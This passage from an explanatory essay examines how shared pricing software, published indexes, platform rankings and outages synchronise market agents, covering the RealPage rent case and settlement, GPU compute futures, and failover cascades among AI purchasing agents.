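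The loop is stronger when a larger share of nearby apartments use the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users raise their rents by 0.8% for every 1% rise in the local average. If a quarter of apartments use the software, the loop gain is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and an initial rise of 1% grows to 1.25%. If three quarters use it, the gain is 0.6 and the rise grows to 2.5%.

Growth could also reinforce itself. When the Justice Department first sued RealPage in 2024, it argued that exchanging data for recommendations strengthened the company's hold on a market where it already had a share of about 80%.

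RealPage also trained the models in its newer program, AI Revenue Management, on pooled data and applied the results to the landlords who used it across the country. These shared models might have led those landlords to respond alike to a change in demand even if the software had hidden their rivals' latest leases.

### The effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 to try to separate two possible effects of pricing software. The software may help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it may lead landlords to set rents as if they were one company.

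The software clearly affected rents partly by helping landlords respond faster to market conditions. In the recession of 2008–2010, landlords with the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar landlords without it. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more vacancies.

The evidence of coordination comes from comparing two programs, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options, which belonged to different companies until RealPage bought the second in 2017. Users of each program charged higher rents and had more vacancies in neighbourhoods where more apartments used the same program, but the number of apartments using the other program made no significant difference. A local boom does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have affected both groups, but rising costs among one program's users might.

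Calder-Wang and Kim then modelled how renters choose apartments in ten cities. A model in which landlords on the same program maximised their joint profit fitted rents before the merger better than one in which each landlord maximised its own. They estimate that this joint pricing raised rents by an average of $25 a month in about 4.2 million apartments in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion.

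The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. According to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), the White House estimate was higher, at $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion nationally. The 2026 paper also cites research that found no market-wide rise in rents from RealPage's 2017 purchase of its rival. That may be because the company kept the two systems separate at first.

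None of these figures measures the daily loop by itself. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and did not explain how the coordination arose. Landlords might have followed one another's increases, or the software might have recommended jointly profitable rents from the start.

Better information can also change rents without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate the effects of information and collusion.

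Fixed capacity could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival. Landlords with full buildings therefore put little pressure on one another's rents even when they compete, so they gain less from coordinating. The article extends the argument to cloud computing.

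RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that the private data lowered rents and reduced vacancies, because signed leases typically have lower rents than advertised. In an earlier statement, RealPage (2024) said that landlords were always free to reject a recommendation and that the software could recommend raising rents, lowering them or leaving them unchanged.

### What the settlement cut

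RealPage and the US Department of Justice agreed to a settlement in November 2025, with no financial penalty or admission of liability. A federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the terms treat the software's rent recommendations separately from the training of its models.

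| Stage | Rivals' private data that RealPage may use |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | None, with two narrow exceptions |
| Training a model | Data at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Local detail in training | No finer than a state for existing models, or the whole country for new ones |

One exception lets a landlord with too little history of its own use data from a property in another metropolitan area. The other allows limited use of survey data from before 30 September 2024. Any limits on recommended increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set them for itself. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four.

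These terms end the daily feedback loop, because last night's leases can no longer affect a rival's recommendation this morning. A much slower loop remains through training, where a lease signed in January 2026 can't influence a model before January 2027. Landlords may still act alike because they share a model.

The software can still use advertised rents, which are public, so one landlord's increase can lead it to recommend a higher rent to another. Common Dreams quotes a critic's objection: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!"

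In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed terms for Willow Bridge, a landlord that manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge's private data affected its rivals' rents, and vice versa. The terms would bar the company's own pricing software from using other landlords' private data, even in training.

However, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) does not count information as private merely because people must pay for it. Commercial price indexes, which can also link separate deals, could therefore still be allowed.

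### A published price for computing power

Companies that build or run AI models often rent graphics chips (GPUs) by the hour. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* explains that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without either knowing. A CFTC request for comment cites an estimate that the computing capacity installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

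Several firms now publish reference prices for this market. One of them, Silicon Data, collects rates from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals and uses them to publish a daily standard price per hour for each type of chip, according to 杨's Chinese-language report *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.

In August, CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced plans for futures on Silicon Data's indexes for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Each contract covers 730 hours of one chip, or about a month (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). CME Group planned to launch them on 5 October, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that regulators would not approve the contracts in time.

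*The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) reports that other exchanges have also partnered with index providers. In late October, Injective, a blockchain network for financial trading, launched an index that lets traders bet on the rental costs of five Nvidia chips, according to *Injective launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals* (Bulusu, 2026).

Financial contracts like these follow an index because it determines how much one side owes the other. A rental contract follows the index only if the two parties agree to that, for example by resetting the hourly rate each month. A purchasing agent follows it if the agent uses it to judge quotes. As these two practices become more common, the index acts more as a shared signal for bilateral deals. If the futures start trading, agents that never buy one will also be able to watch their price move from trade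 to trade.

### When deals follow an index that follows deals

An index can create feedback if its publisher calculates it from the same deals that it influences. Suppose suppliers that ignore the index agree on an average of $2 an hour with their customers. A share w of suppliers instead charge yesterday's index plus 2%. Today's index is the average of all the deals:

today's index = w × 1.02 × yesterday's index + (1 − w) × $2.

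The loop gain is 1.02w. If it is below 1, the index settles at

$2 × (1 − w)/(1 − 1.02w).

| Share of deals that follow the index | Loop gain | Where the index settles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | $2.04 |
| 80% | 0.82 | $2.17 |
| 90% | 0.92 | $2.44 |
| 95% | 0.97 | $3.23 |
| 99% | 1.01 | No limit |

The 2% markup does little harm while half the deals are priced independently, because those deals hold the index down. When 99% of deals take their price from the index, almost nothing holds it down except customers' refusal to pay. A publisher could keep the markup from pushing up the index by leaving those deals out, if enough others remain to calculate it.

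If the index instead follows something the deals don't affect, such as the price of electricity, it is a common cause of the agents' decisions but doesn't create feedback among them. It can still make a thousand agents reject the same supplier's quote on the same morning.

Darrell Duffie, Piotr Dworczak and Haoxiang Zhu argued for published indexes in *Benchmarks in Search Markets* (2017), a mathematical study of markets where customers approach dealers one at a time. Suppose an agent's first quote for renting a chip is $2.60 an hour. Without an index, the agent can't tell whether costs have risen for every supplier or this one is expensive. If the index is at $2.50, the agent has little to gain from asking other suppliers, but if it is at $2, the agent should try elsewhere.

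In their model, a benchmark can bring more customers into the market, direct them to cheaper dealers and save them needless searching. Dealers earn less on each deal but may still want a benchmark because it brings them more business. The benchmark reveals a cost that all dealers share. Deals do not change that cost, so the model does not cover the feedback in the table. Agents that depend on an index could suffer if it disappeared, as currency dealers did in 2016 when they lost a reference price.

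### Rankings and ratings

A platform can also give agents a common signal without publishing a price. Suppose it ranks two equally good storage providers by recent orders, and one has 51 of the last 100 while the other has 49. If 80% of agents choose the higher-ranked one, it gets about 80 of the next 100 orders. Feedback turns a lead of two orders, which may have been due to chance, into a lead of about 60.

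An average customer rating doesn't rise just because a provider gets more orders. If the provider takes on too much work and its service suffers, its rating falls and later agents go elsewhere, which steadies the market. This works only if the rating responds quickly. If poor service takes a month to lower it, thousands of agents may sign up in the meantime.

If a platform's staff compile a ranking without looking at orders, the ranking is only a common cause of the agents' choices. The agents may all choose the top provider, but their choices don't affect the next ranking.

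### When agents lose the same service

A platform can synchronise agents by failing, even if it gives them no information about one another. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, made an important database service in its Northern Virginia region unavailable for nearly three hours. This single fault disrupted websites and apps around the world, including the AI search service Perplexity.

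Feedback that involved no price then delayed the recovery inside Amazon's own systems. According to Amazon's public account, the software managing its servers had to renew contact with a very large number of them once the database returned. This took so long that many attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, which caused further failures. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting parts of the software.

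AI models can become unavailable just as suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

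The order concerned foreign nationals, but every customer lost access. The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to cut off "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models remained available. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department later allowed access for certain trusted partners and that Fable was back worldwide by 1 July.

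When Fable was withdrawn, a business whose purchasing agent ran on it had to switch the agent to another model or do without one. The withdrawal was a common cause of these disruptions, but it could have led to feedback if many customers had moved to the same substitute and overloaded it.

Suppose three providers each handle 60 million requests an hour and have room for 100 million. One shuts down, and all its customers move to the second, which now faces 120 million requests an hour. The two remaining providers can together handle 200 million, which is enough for the total demand of 180 million. What happens next depends on how many customers leave the overloaded service when it slows down.

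| Share of customers that leave an overloaded provider each hour | Load on the second and third providers after one hour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 million and 60 million | The second stays overloaded |
| A quarter | 90 million and 90 million | Both work normally |
| Half | 60 million and 120 million | The overload moves back and forth |
| All | 0 and 180 million | The overload moves back and forth, and is worse |

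In the last two cases, customers react to a slowdown that other customers caused, and by leaving they cause the next slowdown. This is more likely when their agents follow identical rules for switching. The simplest safeguards are for agents to wait a random time before switching and for companies to choose different substitutes in advance.

The most direct evidence of such overload in June would be providers' records of requests, errors and response times for the substitutes, starting with Anthropic's other models. The records would have to show customers leaving one substitute because it had slowed, then slowing the next one they moved to. A general slowdown would not be enough, because demand might have been rising anyway.

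Even with plenty of capacity, a substitute model that was already popular would have made agents more alike, because more of them would then have shared its errors.

### How long prices can stay private

Without a published index, agents might still arrive at something close to a public price by averaging many quotes. Suppose storage costs $20 a terabyte on average, and quotes typically differ from that by $2. If each agent averages 50 independent quotes, its estimate is typically off by $2/√50, or about 28 cents, and two agents' estimates typically differ by about 40 cents.

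A thousand such agents would know the going rate almost as well as if an exchange displayed it. If suppliers' software also raised its quotes whenever orders increased, purchases by one group of agents would raise the next group's estimates of that rate. Feedback would then work much as it does through a public price, except that agents wouldn't react until they next asked for quotes, which could be a few minutes or a few months later.

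The agents' estimates could remain different because suppliers can charge for quotes, limit how many an agent may request or tailor them to each customer. Quotes also leave out what the parties later negotiate, such as a discount for a longer contract. The RealPage settlement restricts competing landlords from pooling private data, but it doesn't prevent buyers from comparing offers.

Some sellers will not want to keep prices secret. A cheap supplier gains if customers can easily see that its rivals charge more, and traders will pay for an index they can bet on. Prices are therefore most likely to stay private for custom work, where two contracts are hard to compare, and less likely to stay private for standard goods that many companies buy. Several competing indexes already track the price of computing power, even though rates vary widely between suppliers and rental periods and nobody can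 store an unused hour.
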